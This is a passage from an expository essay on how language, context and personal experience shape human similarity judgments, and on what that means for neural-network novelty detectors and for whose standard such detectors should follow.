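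Some of the gain from personalizing DreamSim may not come from differences between people. DreamSim learned from variants of a single kind of scene, so weights fitted to anyone's arrangement of varied photographs might have helped. But the last column suggests that the weights captured some individual differences. Another weakness is the use of arrangements, which Verheyen and colleagues advise against for studying individuals.

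### Languages and cultures

People who speak different languages may also disagree about what is similar. English has one word for the bell in a tower and the small bell on a cat's collar, while Japanese calls the large one *kane* and the small one *suzu*. Japanese, in turn, has one word, *mame*, for both beans and peas. Masuda, Ishii and colleagues (2017), in *One Label or Two?*, showed 34 such pairs of pictures to English speakers in Canada and Japanese speakers in Japan. People rated each pair from 0 (identical) to 8 (extremely different). When nobody asked them to name the objects, the average ratings were:

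| Pairs | English speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| One name in English, two in Japanese | 4.16 | 4.77 |
| Two names in English, one in Japanese | 4.65 | 4.29 |

English and Japanese speakers each rated two pictured items as more alike, by about half a point, when their own language had a single name for both. Both groups saw the same pictures, so the pictures alone can't explain why the pattern reversed between them. The effect grew to about 0.8 points when people first wrote down the names. When Masuda and colleagues told people to judge by looks, it shrank to about a third of a point for English speakers and almost disappeared for Japanese speakers.

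The language of the captions a network is trained on could affect which pictures it treats as similar. If English captions use one name for two kinds of bell that Japanese captions name separately, a network trained on the English captions may treat pictures of the two as more similar than a network trained on the Japanese captions would. Fitting the first network to English speakers' similarity judgments wouldn't correct this, because those judgments would tend to agree with the network's.

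Words for broader categories may have less influence. Chinese has the word *tiáowèipǐn* for things that season food, such as pepper, sugar and soy sauce, and English has no exact equivalent. Rissman, Liu and Lupyan (2023), in *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication*, asked 62 speakers of each language to rate the similarity of pairs of words from 20 categories that only one of the languages has a word for. Having a word for the category made no measurable difference to the ratings, although it helped people describe the category to someone else. Rissman and colleagues caution against concluding much from a null result. Their study also differs from that of Masuda and colleagues, which used pictures and names for particular kinds of object.

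The broadest distinctions seem to be widely shared. Hammerly, Stevens and colleagues (2022) had 64 speakers of English, Japanese, Mandarin and Hmong rate the similarity of 39 pictured objects, and all four groups separated natural kinds from artifacts. A network that learns the broad structure of THINGS from mostly English-speaking participants may therefore match the judgments of people elsewhere fairly well. It is riskier to assume this for closer comparisons, such as one bell with another, which matter more for novelty scores.

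Evidence from memory is less direct. *What is memorable across the Pacific Ocean shows evidence of prior learning* (Chen, Wang and Woodman, 2025) compared how well 120 people in China and 120 people in the United States and Canada remembered pictures of objects. The two groups' memorability scores for 600 pictures correlated at 0.69. This doesn't necessarily mean there is a substantial cultural difference, because each score is based on a limited number of people and the paper doesn't report how well two groups from the same country would agree. If such groups correlated at only 0.7, culture would explain almost none of the disagreement between countries.

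The Chinese and North American groups showed some sign of a real difference in what they remembered. Features related to living things predicted about 13% of the variation in memorability that was specific to the Chinese group, but almost none of the variation specific to the North American group. Chen and colleagues attribute this to what people had seen while growing up. Memorability is a poor measure of strangeness, though, so this doesn't show that the groups would find different objects odd.

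### How context changes what looks alike

One person's judgments can also change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart can be grouped with the canoe because both are vehicles, or with the dog because both pictures contain an animal. When people saw a deer as context, they picked the canoe as the odd one out.

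A reweighted feature space can reproduce this. Suppose one number records how much of an animal is in the picture and another how much of a vehicle. The dog is at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). With the same weighted sum of products that Peterson and colleagues used, the similarities are:

| Weights (animal, vehicle) | Dog and cart | Canoe and cart | Dog and canoe | Odd one out |
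|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | Dog |
| Deer as context (2, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | Canoe |

No single set of distances can give both answers. Tversky objected to treating similarity as distance partly for this reason, and Nosofsky replied by letting the weights change with the context.

The context-sensitive model learns how to change the weights. A small network turns the context picture's vector into a matrix B, and the similarity of pictures i and j becomes

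similarity = (Bxᵢ) · (Bxⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the pictures' vectors after a fixed linear transformation. B can stretch or suppress any direction in the feature space, including directions that mix several features. A penalty like gLocal's keeps the result close to ordinary cosine similarity.

In each trial, a person saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers grouped those two with each unchosen picture in turn, counted the unchosen one as the odd one out, and treated the central picture as context. They tested three networks that had already gone through AligNet training. Accuracy was about 59% to 60% with a fixed transformation, and letting the similarities depend on context raised it by about 9 percentage points for each network.

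A model with fixed distances might achieve part of this gain. People had chosen the pictures most similar to the central one, so such a model could do well by rejecting the picture least similar to the context. In the example, it could reject the canoe because a canoe is nothing like a deer. The study compares its model only with versions that receive no context, so it doesn't show how much of the gain requires the distances to change.

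Some of Tversky's original evidence has a similar problem. He asked people which of three drawn faces most resembled a neutral one. Two of the options were always a frowning face and a smiling face, and the third was either a second smiling face or a second frowning one. People chose the original frowning face more often when the other two were smiling. Tversky argued that two smiles make smiling a useful way to group the faces, so the neutral and frowning faces, which both lack a smile, seem more alike.

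But the result could arise without anyone's sense of similarity changing. Suppose half of all people think a neutral face is more like a frown, and half think it's more like a smile. With one frown and two smiles to choose from, 50% pick the frown. With two frowns, the people who prefer a frown divide their choices between them, so the original frown may get only 25%. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments with larger samples and found an average effect of 4.75%. When they asked people to rank the options, which prevents this splitting of choices, they found no sign of an effect.

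Context clearly matters when it determines what people compare things with, as in the deer example. There is much weaker evidence that adding an option changes how similar two other things look. A novelty score already compares each item with a reference set. Its designers might improve it by giving more weight to the dimensions that matter for that set, such as length and straightness for screwdrivers.

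### The same distances, different experience

Two people with identical weights in the same context can still disagree about what is strange if they have seen different things. Suppose both judge screwdrivers only by length. The first has used screwdrivers of 20, 22 and 25 centimetres, and the second has used those and one of 9 centimetres. A new screwdriver of 8 centimetres differs by 12 centimetres from the closest one the first person knows, but by only 1 centimetre from the closest one the second knows. They would agree on how similar any two screwdrivers are, but the first person would find the new one odd and the second would hardly notice it.

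Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced and idiosyncratic neural representations of personally typical scenes*, looked for effects of this kind of personal experience. They asked participants to draw typical rooms of six kinds, such as a kitchen, an office and a café, and turned the drawings into computer-made scenes in a standard style. Participants then saw scenes very briefly and identified the kind of room more accurately when a scene was based on their own drawing than when it was based on someone else's. Scenes based on photographs they had copied gave no such advantage, so the act of drawing probably doesn't explain the result.

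The six kinds of room were also easier to tell apart from a person's brain activity when the scenes matched that person's own drawings, for about 50 milliseconds starting 175 milliseconds after a scene appeared. But for those scenes, the similarities between brain responses were matched less well by the last two layers of a network trained to classify scenes than they were for the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that a kitchen that is typical for one person activates that person's own idea of a kitchen, which a network trained on one collection of photographs can't represent.

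The experiment shows that a kitchen can be typical for one person and less typical for another. It also suggests that experience may change how the brain represents the scenes themselves, as well as the reference set. However, nobody rated the scenes for strangeness, and people may have drawn features of rooms they knew well, although Wang and colleagues told them not to draw their own.

A detector given everything a person has seen wouldn't reproduce that person's judgments. Someone who inspects broken screwdrivers all day has seen thousands of bent shafts. If the reference set included them all, the detector would give a bent shaft a very low novelty score, but the inspector still knows that it's abnormal. The reference set should instead contain what the person regards as normal, which requires asking them.

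### Whose standard should a detector use?

A pooled standard suits a product with many users because it averages out careless answers and doesn't require every user to answer questions. The gains from personal models have also been modest so far, such as the six percentage points for choices among faces. A personal standard makes more sense for a tool that serves one person, such as a program that picks out the unusual pictures in their photo collection.

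Averaging people's ratings works badly when they are divided. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, give the example of face tattoos, which some people consider taboo and others stylish. An average rating of "slightly strange" could describe almost nobody's view. Their model instead sorts people into groups by their answers and gives each group its own weights on a network's vectors, so it can predict what each group would say about something new. But Higashi found that preferences in art varied continuously, without separate groups, so any dividing line there would be somewhat arbitrary.

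Expert judgments are better when most people don't know which differences matter. A mechanic may know that a slight discoloration means the steel has overheated, while most people would ignore it and object to a harmless but ugly handle. Experts can also be too tolerant, because their work may have made them familiar with rare designs that would alarm an ordinary user.

Averaging people's novelty scores could be dangerous for a conservative concept. Suppose three people would give a design scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.4. The average is 0.3, so the design passes, even though the third person may be the only one who noticed the problem. Rejecting any design that even one person finds strange would catch it, but that rule becomes unworkable with many people. If 20 people each reject a different random 5% of ordinary designs, about 64% of ordinary designs will be rejected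 by at least one person. A more practical rule would reject a design if several people find it strange, or if one person with relevant expertise does. Both versions need separate scores for different people, which a network with one pooled set of distances and one reference set can't provide.
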